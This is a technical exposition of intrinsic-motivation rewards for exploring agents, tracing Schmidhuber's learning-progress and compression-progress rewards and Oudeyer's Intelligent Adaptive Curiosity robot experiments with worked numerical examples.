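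But the subtraction has to be accurate. If the designer underestimates the coin's noise and subtracts only 0.2, each flip still yields a reward of 0.05. The lamp's reward falls below that at the sixth press, and the agent then flips the coin forever, so subtracting too little delays its capture by only a few presses. If the designer instead subtracts too much, such as 0.5 from the lamp's reward, the second press yields nothing and the agent abandons the lamp before the model has finished learning about it.

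An exploring agent doesn't know the entropy of each outcome when it starts, because that would require knowing the environment's true dynamics, which it is exploring to learn. A remedy must therefore exclude the entropy term from the reward without knowing its size in advance, using only the agent's observations and how its models change as they learn.

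## Rewarding improvement instead of error

Rewarding an agent for the fall in its expected error, which researchers call learning progress, removes noise from the reward. The coin's expected squared error is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), and learning changes only the first term. Subtracting the expected error after learning from the expected error before it therefore cancels p(1 − p).

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber criticised his own error reward and proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its model's predictions. He wanted agents to spend less training time on parts of the world that their model already predicts well or is unlikely to learn to predict better. The agent should learn which actions tend to improve the model and prefer those.

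### The lamp and the coin again

The lamp's switch produces squared errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The first press lowers the error by 0.5 and the second by 0.25, so the agent collects

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1

Once the model outputs 0.5, the agent earns no reward from the coin on average, because 0.25 is the lowest expected error the model can reach. If the model had started at 0, its expected error would have been 0.5, so the agent would have earned 0.25 in total while the model learned that heads and tails are equally common, and nothing afterwards.

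Slow learning no longer increases the total reward, as it did with the error reward. If each try multiplies the error by q, the progress adds up to 1 for every q below 1, since the error falls from 1 towards 0. The factor q only affects how soon the reward arrives. The first try yields 0.5 if q = 0.5 and 0.1 if q = 0.9, so an agent that always takes the larger reward tries the easy object three times before it turns to the hard one, which is the order Schmidhuber wanted.

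### The confidence module

An agent can observe its world model's individual errors but not its expected error, so Schmidhuber added a second predictor, the confidence module C. C receives the same input as the world model and learns how wrong the model's prediction is likely to be, as the extra unit did in his first implementation. It can estimate either the probability that the prediction fails or the expected size of the error, for the whole observation or for each component. In the experiments, it predicted the absolute error.

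After each step, the algorithm updates C and compares its outputs for the same input before and after the update:

r_int = C_before − C_after

If C moves a fraction η of the way towards the latest error e, this reward equals η(C_before − e). It is positive when the model's error is lower than C_before and negative when it is higher. Learning Progress Monitoring (Hou et al., 2025) likewise compares the model's current error with an expected error that a second network has learned.

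If C is a table with one entry per input, the rewards for an input add up to C's first output minus its last. For the lamp, the total is 1 if C starts at 1, as before. If C starts at 0, the total is 0, and with η = 0.5 the first press earns a reward of −0.5, because C's output rises as it learns that the model predicts the lamp badly. Schmidhuber gave C random starting values, so negative rewards could at first discourage the agent from exploring a new part of the world.

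### The learning loop

From any time t₀, the controller tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^(t − t₀) ΔC(t + 1)

The sum is over all t ≥ t₀, and ΔC is the positive or negative reward just defined. Discounting by γ favours things the model learns fast. With γ = 0.9 and an accurate estimate of expected error, the discounted sum is 0.91 for the lamp and 0.53 for an object with q = 0.9, although both sums are 1 without discounting.

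The system has four networks: the world model M, the confidence module C, the controller A and an evaluator Q, which estimates the return from each action in each situation. At every time step, the algorithm goes through this loop:

1. With a fixed probability, the agent takes the action that A proposes. Otherwise it acts at random.
2. M predicts the next observation, the agent acts, and the algorithm adjusts M and C to the result. The reward r is the change in C's output plus any extrinsic reward.
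3. The algorithm updates the evaluator: Q(x, a) ← (1 − α)Q(x, a) + α(r + γU(x′)), where U(x′) is the estimated value of the new situation x′.
4. It trains A to propose the action with the highest Q value in situation x.
5. It sets U(x) to the Q value of that action.

Step 3 is the Q-learning update in a slightly different notation. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the old Q value a second time, apparently by mistake.)

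An agent rewarded for improvement can learn to seek out progress in places it hasn't visited. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives the example of a world full of closed boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. After opening a few of each, the controller can learn to open the next red box. This requires the evaluator to generalise from colour, which a network can do but a table with a separate entry for each box cannot.

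### The 100-state experiment

Reiner Wahnsiedler carried out the one experiment in Schmidhuber's paper. The agent moved around a two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's summed squared error on the deterministic reactions alone fell up to ten times faster with the curiosity reward than with random search. Schmidhuber explained that the curious agent soon found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them.

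He gave almost no other details and referred readers to a technical report. The paper doesn't include the number of runs, how often the advantage came close to tenfold, or how much of the world was random. The size of the advantage could depend heavily on how much was random. If only 10 of the 100 states had been learnable, an agent that stayed among them would have visited each one ten times as often as an agent that spread its visits evenly. With 50 learnable states, it would have visited each one only twice as often.

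Schmidhuber also compared the agent only with random search. The experiment shows that directed exploration can beat undirected exploration in a partly random world. We can't tell how much of the advantage came from rewarding improvement, because he didn't report how an error-seeking agent performed in the same world.

### Measuring progress on the sample just learned

The obvious way to measure progress directly, without C, is to compute the model's error on an observation, train the model on that observation, and then compute the error on it again.

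This measure fails for the coin. Suppose the model outputs 0.5 and always moves a tenth of the way towards what it observes. If the coin lands heads, which counts as 1, the output rises to 0.55. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0.45² = 0.2025, so the agent earns a reward of 0.0475. Tails would have earned it the same amount. The agent therefore gets a reward for every flip as long as the model keeps taking steps of this size, which brings back the noisy-TV problem.

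The model has not improved, however. Its expected error on the next flip is now 0.05² + 0.25 = 0.2525, slightly more than before.

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) derived the general rule in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, a study of how a network should choose its next training task. The gradient sets the direction and size of each update. For small steps, the average gain on the sample just learned equals the true progress plus a term proportional to the gradient's variance. The coin's updates cancel on average but vary from flip to flip, so the whole reward comes from the variance. If two tasks offer equal progress, the agent prefers the one with the more variable gradient.

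They correct this by testing the model on a fresh sample from the same task. After the flip above, a second flip gives a measured gain of 0.0475 if it is heads and a loss of 0.0525 if it is tails. The average is −0.0025, the true change. But the individual measurements vary more, and an agent exploring a world cannot always return to the same situation for a second sample.

The bias did less harm in Graves and colleagues' experiments than the formula might suggest. For conventionally trained networks, the gain on the training sample was the most consistent signal, and on 20 question-answering tasks it helped more than the gain on a fresh sample. However, each measurement was averaged over a batch of 16 or 32 sequences, which reduces the variance term. An agent that learns from one observation at a time does not get this reduction.

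How much reward the agent earns from noise also depends on how the model learns. A model that averages all the coin flips it has seen moves its prediction only a thousandth of the way toward the outcome on the thousandth flip, so the agent earns about 0.0005. Elmoznino and colleagues define learning progress as the gain in log probability of the observation just learned, and state that an agent earns nothing from pure noise. This is true in the long run for an ideal Bayesian predictor, because its steps shrink in the same way, but false for a network that keeps a constant step size.

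### How the 1991 rewards avoid the trap

C's output changes in proportion to the difference between the latest error and the error C predicted. Suppose C predicts a squared error of 0.25 for the coin and η = 0.1. The first flip produces an error of 0.25, so the reward is zero. The model then outputs 0.55, and the next flip gives a reward of 0.00475 for heads or −0.00525 for tails. Over many flips, the positive and negative rewards must nearly cancel, because they add up to the total fall in C's output, which cannot keep falling while the model keeps making errors.

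The rewards cancel out only if some of them can be negative. cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, an informal reconstruction of the 1991 idea, rewards the fall in average error but replaces negative values with zero. A purely random region therefore gives a reward of about 0.04 per step indefinitely, and in one run the agent visited it more often than a region the model had already learned.

Schmidhuber also described a variant without C. A network H learns to predict the change that learning will cause in the model's output, and the reward is the absolute value of H's prediction. For the coin, the changes are +0.05 after heads and −0.05 after tails, so H learns to predict about zero. If the same model starts with an output of 0 for the lamp, the changes are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. These are all positive, so H's prediction is clearly positive.

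The averaging must come before the absolute value. Both of the coin's changes have an absolute value of 0.05, so a network that averaged absolute values would reward every flip. Even with the correct order, H's prediction fluctuates around zero, and the absolute value turns these fluctuations into a small reward. Schmidhuber recommended a small learning rate for H, which keeps the fluctuations small.

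He mentioned that one could predict changes in the model's weights in the same way. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) use a similar principle in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*. They keep a running average of the model's past gradients, in which noise tends to cancel out, and reward samples whose gradients are large for the weights that this average is still changing. In tests on images with random labels, an error-seeking agent preferred the noisiest task, while their agent divided its time almost evenly between tasks with different amounts of noise instead of avoiding the noisier ones.

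### Slow and noisy estimates

An agent needs many samples to detect a small fall in its average error. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four and the model outputs 0.75 as the probability of heads. The squared error is 0.0625 for heads and 0.5625 for tails, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. For a fall of 0.01 in the average error to be twice its standard error, the agent would have to compare two sets of about 3,750 flips each. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) likewise notes that estimates of progress based on an agent's history are worse when the history contains fewer samples.

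*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) shows how much can depend on the averaging period. At each step, the agent chose which of four quantities to observe: a constant, a slowly drifting value and two noisy signals with fixed means. Ideally, it would soon stop choosing the constant, then the noisy signals, and finally concentrate on the drifting value. One of the rewards was the size of the change between two averages of recent squared errors. When the predictors used a constant step size, only one of twelve settings for these averages produced the right behaviour. That setting used the last 1,000 errors, so the agent received no reward for the first 1,000 steps.

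The controller lags behind this reward, as it does behind the error reward. *Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021) describes how policies must "unlearn" their preference for areas that are no longer novel, which slows exploration. To address this, it trains two policies in parallel and regularly resets the one that has collected less intrinsic reward. In Schmidhuber's small world, updating the Q values frequently was enough for the controller to keep up.

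### Dependence on the learning algorithm

Learning progress depends on both the model and its learning algorithm, so the same observation can be rewarding for one agent but not another. This is useful when a model lacks the capacity to learn something, but it also makes the agent's curiosity depend on the flaws of its learning algorithm. Blad and colleagues point out that a network's error can stay flat for a long time and then fall abruptly, or rise temporarily before it falls. An agent rewarded for reducing its error would receive nothing while the error stayed flat and lose reward while it rose, so the agent might move on to something else just before the error fell.

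When a quantity drifts, the model has to keep learning just to stop its error from rising, so the agent should keep observing the quantity even though the error never falls for long. Linke and colleagues conclude that rewards for improvement can work badly in such settings. They had more success with a reward for any change in a predictor's weights, provided that each predictor adjusted its own step size. The step sizes shrank on noisy signals, which reduced the reward for observing them. With constant step sizes, the same reward drew the agent to the noise.

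They argue that the predictor should ignore noise, and that a simple reward is enough once it does. Their test had only one state and predictors with a single weight, so this requirement was easier to meet than it would be for a large network. But they correctly attribute the fault in the coin example to the predictor, since a model that still takes large update steps after a million flips is a poor learner regardless of the reward its agent receives.

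### Forgetting and relearning

Networks can lose what they have learned, because training on one task changes weights also used for another. Suppose practising with the bell raises the model's error on the lamp from 0 to 0.5. An agent that measures progress only on its current activity doesn't count this increase. When it returns to the lamp, it earns 0.5 as the model relearns what it had already learned. If relearning the lamp in turn worsens the model's predictions of the bell, the agent can alternate between the two indefinitely and collect reward without lasting gains in knowledge.

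Some reward for relearning is reasonable, since an agent should restore knowledge it has lost. The problem is rewarding the recovery without penalizing the loss. If Schmidhuber's C were a table, the unexpectedly large errors on the agent's return would raise C's output, and this penalty would offset the later reward. But C was a network in his experiment, so training on the bell can also raise its output for the lamp, and the agent receives no penalty for a rise that happens while it is away from the lamp.

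In his 2010 paper, Schmidhuber requires the old and new models to be tested on the agent's entire history. If the lamp and the bell appear equally often in that history, a gain of 0.5 on one and a loss of 0.5 on the other cancel, so going back and forth earns no reward. Each test takes more computation as the history grows, and after a million observations, a single comparison takes two million predictions. Both of his 1991 rewards avoid this growing computation by measuring only the recent effects of learning, so the agent can still earn reward by going back and forth.

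## From learning progress to compression progress

Squared error is awkward as a basis for a curiosity reward because it depends on the choice of units. If a robot measures distance in millimetres instead of metres, its squared errors become a million times larger, and progress on its distance sensor outweighs progress on everything else. Probabilities don't depend on the units. Between 1995 and 2008, Schmidhuber and his colleagues replaced the fall in error first with information gain and then with compression progress, which measures learning in saved bits.

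### Information gain in 1995

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, gave their agent a world model made of counts. For each action in each state, the model records how often the agent has tried it and which states followed. If an action has led to state k in three of four tries, the model gives k a probability of 0.75. After each step, the algorithm compares the new probabilities p′ with the old probabilities p and computes one of three rewards:

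- the total change, Σ |p′ₖ − pₖ|
- the change in entropy, |H(p′) − H(p)|
- the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p′ₖ log(p′ₖ / pₖ)

The divergence can be interpreted as a saving in bits. An efficient code gives an event of probability p a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the model raises its estimate for heads from 0.5 to 0.75. Heads then takes 0.42 bits instead of 1, and tails takes 2 bits instead of 1. If the new estimate is correct, the new code saves an average of 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.19 bits per flip, which equals the divergence.

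Storck and colleagues state that all three rewards shrink in proportion to 1/c, where c is the number of tries. This is right for the total change, which for a fair coin with equal counts is 0.091 after 10 flips and 0.0099 after 100. The divergence depends on the square of the change, so it shrinks like 1/c², falling from 0.006 bits to 0.00007 over the same flips. Over a long life, rewards that shrink like 1/c add up to a total that grows slowly but without limit, while the total for 1/c² stays finite.

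In this design, the agent gets no curiosity reward for deterministic events, so it would never receive one in a fully deterministic world. Storck and colleagues set the reward for the first try of any action to zero, and after one press of the lamp's switch the model already gives the flash a probability of 1, so later presses don't change its prediction.

They tested the agent in a chain of 100 states with 100 actions each. In the first 99 states, one action leads to the next state and the others leave the agent where it is. In the last state, every action sends the agent to a random state, so the last state contains nearly everything that takes many samples to learn. The curious agent's reward was the change in entropy. The table shows how many steps the agents needed for the entropy of their estimates, summed over all states and actions, to reach a given level. The true value is 460.5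 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Entropy reached | Random exploration | Curious agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 3.0 million steps | 1.1 million steps | 2.7 |
| 370 | 29 million steps | 2.5 million steps | 12 |
| 459 | 1.6 billion steps | 26 million steps | 62 |

The advantage starts small because Q-learning first has to find the reward. In a ten-state version, random exploration still had a slightly better model after 8,192 steps and fell behind only later. No explorer could be much more than a hundred times faster than random exploration on this chain, because after each visit to the last state, an agent that knows the way needs about 50 steps to return, while one that acts at random needs about 5,000.

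We can't tell from this experiment whether information gain is a better reward than prediction error. The only noisy state was also the only one with much left to learn, so an agent that sought errors would have gone to the same place. Storck and colleagues published figures only for the total change and the change in entropy, which had worked best. They reported no results for the divergence, which Schmidhuber later described as the 1995 reward.

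### Two modules that bet against each other

A table of counts can only discover how often one state follows another. In 1997, Schmidhuber built a system that could look for any regularity a program can express. As Schmidhuber describes it, two modules, the left brain and the right brain, write programs in a general programming language and bet on what the programs will do. A round goes as follows:

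1. One module proposes an experiment, which is a program that acts on the world or on the agent's internal memory and computes a result.
2. It predicts the result and stakes some of its intrinsic reward on the prediction.
3. The other module either declines or accepts the bet by making a contrary prediction.
4. If it accepts, the system runs the program, and the loser pays the winner.

Suppose the left brain has learned that the switch makes the lamp flash, and the right brain predicts no flash. The left brain wins the bet. Once the right brain has learned from its loss, both modules predict the flash, and the left brain has to find another experiment whose result the right brain would predict wrongly. Betting on a fair coin at even stakes brings neither module a lasting gain, because each wins half the bets, and the experiment takes time that could go to a bet with a higher expected reward.

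The modules also don't have to predict every detail of an observation, which is an advantage over a model that must predict all the pixels. A program can reduce a video of a tree to a single answer, such as whether the leaves are moving, and the modules can bet on that answer while ignoring the position of each leaf.

The weakness is that an outcome counts as novel only if the opposing module cannot yet predict it. If both modules are wrong in the same way, they make the same prediction, so neither can win a bet by testing it. In Schmidhuber's simulations, the system's skills developed in several stages, and in one example betting helped the agent collect extrinsic reward sooner. He later suggested rebuilding the system with a more powerful learning algorithm and acknowledged that it did not guarantee optimal behaviour.

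### Prediction as compression

Any good predictor can also compress data. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 readings from a sensor that is either on or off, and its model predicts 990 of them correctly. The agent can reconstruct the whole record from the model and a list of the ten failures. Each position takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 100 bits instead of the original 1,000. If the model outputs probabilities, the number of bits needed to encode each reading is its surprisal, so a model with lower total surprisal produces a shorter record.

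A measure of compression progress must also include the length of the model. A large network could reduce its error on 1,000 random bits to zero by memorising them, and it would be rewarded for progress if the reward depended only on errors. But storing those bits takes up about 1,000 bits in the model, so the complete description is no shorter than before.

Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, proposed program length as one measure of a model's performance, and in 2008 Schmidhuber built his whole account of curiosity on it. Let p be a program that reproduces the agent's history h, and let l(p) be its length in bits. Then

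C(p, h) = l(p)

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

The old and new programs must reproduce the same history. If the agent compared the old program on yesterday's history with the new program on today's longer one, the extra observations would lengthen the second code and could hide the progress.

Suppose the agent's history is 1,000 bits of a repeating pattern, stored uncompressed. The compressor then finds a 50-bit program that prints the pattern, and the agent receives a one-time reward of 1,000 − 50 = 950 bits. If the agent watches another 1,000 bits of the pattern, the same program predicts them all (apart from a few extra bits to specify when to stop). The old and new code have the same length, so the reward is zero. Finding the program in two stages gives the same total reward, with 600 bits for compressing the history from 1,000 bits to 400 and 350 for compressing it further to 50.

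An agent almost certainly earns nothing for a history of 1,000 random bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories but fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ programs of 990 bits or less, so fewer than one history in 500 has a program that would save even 10 bits. Noise also doesn't reduce the reward for a pattern recorded alongside it. If the agent has recorded both the pattern and the random bits, its code shrinks from 2,000 bits to 1,050, and it still earns 950.

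### The digits of π and the cost of time

The digits of π show how much an agent's reward depends on the kind of compressor it has. A simple statistical learner needs about 33,200 bits to encode 10,000 digits, or 3.32 bits per digit, and it never makes progress. A compressor that searches through programs might find a program of, say, 1,000 bits that computes all the digits. Its agent would then earn a reward of about 32,200 bits, which the 1995 agent could never have earned.

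But the reward for compressing the digits of π comes all at once, when the compressor finds a short program that generates them. Until then, the digits look as unpromising as noise, and a controller that has learned to avoid unpromising data will stop collecting them. Compression progress can therefore reward a discovery without helping the agent make it, unless there are partial discoveries along the way.

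Program length also ignores how long a program runs. Schmidhuber's alternative adds the logarithm of the running time τ:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h)

Saving one bit of length then counts the same as halving the running time. A 50-bit program that needs 2²⁰ steps has a total of 70. A 55-bit program that does the same job in 2¹⁰ steps has a total of 65, so replacing the first with the second earns a reward of 5, although the new program is longer. This reward encourages an agent to look for faster explanations as well as shorter ones.

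### The controller and the compressor

Finding a better compressor may take far longer than a single action, so Schmidhuber lets the two parts of the agent run side by side. The controller repeats a short loop. It chooses an action, observes the result, checks whether any curiosity reward has arrived (usually none has) and updates itself. Meanwhile, the compressor repeats a slower one:

1. Copy the history up to now.
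2. Measure the length of the current code for that history.
3. Run a learning algorithm that tries to shorten the code.
4. Measure the new length on the same copy.
5. Send the difference to the controller as reward.

The compressor can do part of this work while the agent "sleeps". It can also shorten the code for old observations without receiving new ones, so an agent may earn reward by reprocessing what it has already observed.

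The separation makes the controller's task harder. By the time a reward arrives, the agent may have taken thousands of further actions, and the controller has to work out which of its actions led to the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes 1,000 steps late counts for only 0.00004 of its value. Schmidhuber's formula has no discounting, so late rewards keep their full value, but the controller still has to identify the action responsible. He suggests signalling to the controller when each evaluation begins.

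### Obstacles in practice

An agent that tests both models on its entire history after every observation makes about a trillion predictions in its first million steps. If it tests only when its history has doubled in length, it makes about four million, but its rewards are delayed. If it learns something just after the test at half a million observations, it gets no reward for it until the history reaches a million.

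Schmidhuber is less worried about storage. He estimates that a human brain, using half its synapses at 6 bits each, could record about 100,000 bits per second for a lifetime, which is comparable to the data rate of a film of reasonable quality. The brain might therefore have enough space, but the estimate isn't evidence that it uses the space this way.

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every history. An algorithm can only approximate the length of that program, known as the Kolmogorov complexity, from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs. An agent that fails to compress some data therefore can't in general tell whether the data are random or its search missed a shorter program.

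Choosing the best actions is just as hard. Schmidhuber describes the ideal way to maximise future compression progress as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable environment, but no computer can run it. He also proposes his own Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its code when it can prove that the change is useful. Such ideal agents would work out when exploring is worthwhile. Schmidhuber argues for building curiosity in because a real agent with limited computing time would take far too long to work this out. His argument assumes that curiosity does more good than harm.

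*Coherence Progress*, by Schaul, Pape and colleagues, avoids the demands of learning in another way, by measuring interestingness with a fixed compressor instead of one that improves.

### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) applies the same idea to skills. The agent has a problem-solving program, called the solver, and a growing list of problems it can solve. PowerPlay searches for a new problem together with a change to the solver. It accepts the pair only if the current solver fails at the new problem and the changed solver succeeds at it while still solving everything on the list.

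Suppose the solver can add one-digit numbers. PowerPlay might propose the problem of adding two-digit numbers, along with a change to the solver that makes this possible. If the change ruins one-digit addition, PowerPlay rejects it, so the agent cannot gain by forgetting one skill and learning another. The search starts with pairs of problems and changes that are simple and quick to test, which tends to produce problems just beyond the solver's present ability. A new problem may also be to solve the old ones faster or with a shorter program, in which case compression progress counts as a new skill.

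Like the full history, the list takes longer to check as it grows, although the agent can skip problems that don't depend on the part of the solver it has changed. A harder difficulty is that the two conditions don't require a problem to be worth solving. The agent can satisfy both by memorising one more arbitrary number. Compression progress would give no reward for that, since the number takes as many bits inside the solver as outside it.

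### Was the 1991 reward already compression progress?

When Schmidhuber reinterpreted his early work in 2008, he also described the 1991 agent as maximising an approximation of the expected changes in how compressible its data were.

In the 1991 paper, Schmidhuber defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". He expresses the reward as a change in the model's estimated reliability and doesn't mention code length. He published a method for compressing histories in 1992, but its purpose was to help networks learn long sequences.

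The later claim has some mathematical basis. If a model assumes that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the surprisal of an observation in bits is a constant plus 0.72 times the squared error, so reducing the squared error by 1 saves 0.72 bits. The confidence module in the 1991 experiment predicted the absolute error, which can be converted to bits in a similar way if one assumes a distribution with a sharper peak.

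However, the conversion accounts only for the prediction errors. The 1991 reward did not penalise a larger or more complicated model, and it could miss a loss of knowledge about situations the agent was not currently in. Schmidhuber acknowledged much of this in 2006, when he wrote that no earlier implementation had used the kind of performance measure he now considered justified and that all of them had made "major simplifying assumptions". The 1991 reward is therefore a local approximation to compression progress, but Schmidhuber recognised the connection only later, as he did with the minimax reading of the 1990 proposal.

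### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber also uses compression to explain why people enjoy art, music and jokes. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), the beauty an observer perceives corresponds to how well the observer can currently compress the data. The 2010 version gives formulas. For data D and an observer O at time t,

beauty B(D, O, t) = −(number of bits O needs to encode D)

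interestingness I(D, O, t) = dB/dt

(The 2008 paper leaves out the minus sign, apparently by mistake, since it also calls the simplest of several comparable patterns the most beautiful.)

Suppose an observer needs 800 bits to encode a picture at first sight, 500 after a minute, and 480 from the second minute on. The picture's interestingness is 300 bits in the first minute, 20 in the second and zero afterwards. Its beauty is greatest at the end, when it has become boring. The theory thus separates beauty from interestingness, which people often treat as the same, and makes both depend on the observer.

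The compression progress theory predicts that a listener will avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, and will prefer a song whose patterns they don't yet know but can learn quickly. Schmidhuber adds that people who have studied the rules of Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people who haven't, because they can find its structure.

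Schmidhuber's example of a joke is the statement that the "Four Big F's" drive all living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects another F needs extra bits to encode the last word. A moment later, the reader connects it with the word they expected and can encode the whole sentence in fewer bits, and this saving is the fun. A random last word would be just as unexpected, but it would never become easier to encode, so it would not be funny. Schmidhuber considers this later saving the element missing from theories that explain humour by surprise alone.

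He treats science the same way. Newton's law of gravity is a short program that compresses observations of many falling objects, and he calls an unusually large improvement in compression a discovery. Scientists write down the regularity they have found, whereas someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to describe it.

### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence is informal, and Schmidhuber called it "anecdotal". He drew a butterfly and a vase entirely from arcs of circles that follow a simple rule, and wrote that many observers enjoy learning how simple the drawing is. But he didn't say how many observers there were or compare the drawing with a similar one that doesn't follow the rule. He also reported grinning at himself in a mirror whenever he made progress at juggling.

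The best experimental support he cites is a 2005 study by Itti and Baldi. They found that the divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing a new image predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier measures did. The study concerns where people look, not what they find beautiful or funny, and it tests a reward like the one from 1995 rather than one based on code length.

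Berlyne's finding that looking time first rises and then falls with complexity also fits the theory, but it fits equally well with the older view that a work of art should contain an ideal ratio of expected to unexpected information. Schmidhuber rejects any fixed ratio because he measures a work's value by how fast a particular observer's code for it is shrinking.

This theory does not easily explain why people listen to some songs for years after they can predict every note, when interestingness should be zero. Schmidhuber can reply that such a song may remind the listener of a first kiss, a kind of pleasure he explicitly excludes from the theory. The reply is reasonable, but it also protects the theory from refutation. Nobody can yet count the bits a brain uses to encode a melody, so a defender can attribute any unexpected liking to other pleasures and any unexpected dislike to the listener's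 compressor.

The theory also fails to distinguish jokes from other sudden simplifications. Someone who realises that the buses on a long timetable leave every 20 minutes saves far more bits than the Four F's joke can, but doesn't laugh. Compression progress may be part of what makes a joke enjoyable, but something else must make it funny. A related worry is that one could produce large savings artificially, for instance by encrypting a simple text and later revealing the key.

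Schmidhuber proposed a direct test of the central claim, in which people would try to predict sequences of events with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding they found the experience as their predictions improved. The ratings should peak when the predictions are improving fastest and fall to zero once they are perfect or stop improving. It would also be useful to compare two sequences that are equally surprising at the start, only one of which has a pattern to learn. A theory based on surprise predicts the same initial pleasure from both, while Schmidhuber's predicts that only the learnable one will become rewarding.

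## Learning progress by region and by goal, in robots and in people

Learning progress is harder to measure on a robot than in Schmidhuber's world of 100 separate states. A robot's sensors and motors take continuous values, so it never encounters exactly the same situation twice and first has to determine which situations are similar enough to compare.

### Why successive errors mislead

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (2004), start from the simplest measure. The robot averages its latest 150 prediction errors, and its progress is the fall in that average:

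progress(t) = −(Ē(t) − Ē(t − 150))

This formula rewards a robot for switching to a more predictable activity as if it had learned something. Suppose a robot keeps ramming a wall and cannot predict how it will bounce, so its average error stays at 0.8. It then stops and looks at the wall, a view it predicts with an average error of 0.05. Within 150 steps the average falls by 0.75, although the model has learned nothing.

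Oudeyer and Kaplan warn that such a robot would alternate between ramming walls and staring at them. Returning to ramming raises the average error again, so alternating yields a net reward only if the agent ignores losses. The formula also fails for a robot that, like theirs, looks only one step ahead. Its past errors are the same whichever action it considers, so the action with the highest predicted progress is the one with the lowest predicted error, and the robot would settle on the most predictable thing it can do.

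They solve this by comparing each situation only with earlier situations of the same kind. The error then stays at 0.8 for ramming and 0.05 for staring, so neither is rewarded.

### Splitting experience into regions

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe the full method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC). It treats each combination of sensor readings and motor settings as a point in a "sensorimotor space" and divides that space as the robot gains experience:

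1. The robot starts with a single region that covers the whole space. A region stores its own examples and has its own predictor, called an expert.
2. When a region has collected about 250 examples, the algorithm cuts it in two along one dimension. It picks the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
3. After each action, the robot adds the squared prediction error to the list of the region in which the action fell.
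4. A region's progress is the recent fall in its smoothed error.
5. To choose its next action, the robot samples some candidates, finds the region of each and takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Occasionally it acts at random, which lets it discover progress elsewhere.

The cut in step 2 minimises the sum of the outcome variances in the two parts, each weighted by its number of examples. Suppose 125 actions left a toy at distance 0, and another 125 left it at distances with mean 5 and variance 4. A cut that separates the two groups gives 125 × 0 + 125 × 4 = 500, while one that leaves them evenly mixed in both parts gives about 2,060.

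Separate experts also protect the robot from forgetting, because training one expert does not change the others. Each error curve covers many actions, so a single lucky prediction has little effect on it. But a region's progress is only meaningful if the region contains one kind of activity. The first region contains everything, so early on the robot has no basis for preferring one action to another.

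Oudeyer and colleagues first tested IAC on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy and tried to predict its distance from the toy. The robot could emit sounds. Sounds in the lowest third of the frequency range made the toy move at random. Sounds in the middle third made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. Sounds in the top third made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero.

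For the first 250 steps, the robot used all frequencies equally. It then concentrated on the top third, where prediction was easy, and later moved to the middle third. It rarely used the lowest third. Over 100 repetitions, its error on the middle third levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than that of a robot acting at random, and at a lower value. At first, though, the random robot had the lower error, because a third of its actions fell in the middle third while the curious robot was still concentrating on the top third.

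This experiment also included an otherwise identical robot that sought the largest predicted error, a comparison missing from Schmidhuber's 1991 paper. Oudeyer and colleagues report that IAC learned the middle zone faster than this robot too, but their figures for the 100 repetitions cover only IAC and random action.

### The playground experiment

The main test used an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head (with parameters for pan and tilt), bash with a leg (strength and angle) and crouch to bite in the direction it was looking (depth). Three sensors detected whether an object was visible, whether something was in the robot's mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing. The robot's program did not specify that biting only had an effect when the robot faced the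 right toy, or that the robot had to look at a toy to detect it swinging.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began by acting at random and almost never hit or bit anything. It then spent a period just moving its head, before trying to bite in all directions and then to bash in all directions. After looking around one of the objects for a while, it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on bashing the toy it could bash.

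Each run on the real robot took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues used a simulation to see how typical this sequence was. They recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the playground on them and ran IAC 200 times in it. The robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of regular successful bashing in 78 per cent. The full order appeared in 34 per cent of runs, with looking first, undirected biting before successful biting, and undirected bashing before successful bashing. Some runs differed markedly, for instance with bashing before biting.

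The designers did not program this order, but they influenced it through the movements they built in. Looking uses two parameters, biting adds a third, and bashing has four, including the direction of gaze, so the order largely follows the number of parameters. Oudeyer and colleagues did not report testing an error-seeking robot in the playground. The experiment shows that progress by region can produce stages in a physical robot, but not how much it improved the robot's learning.

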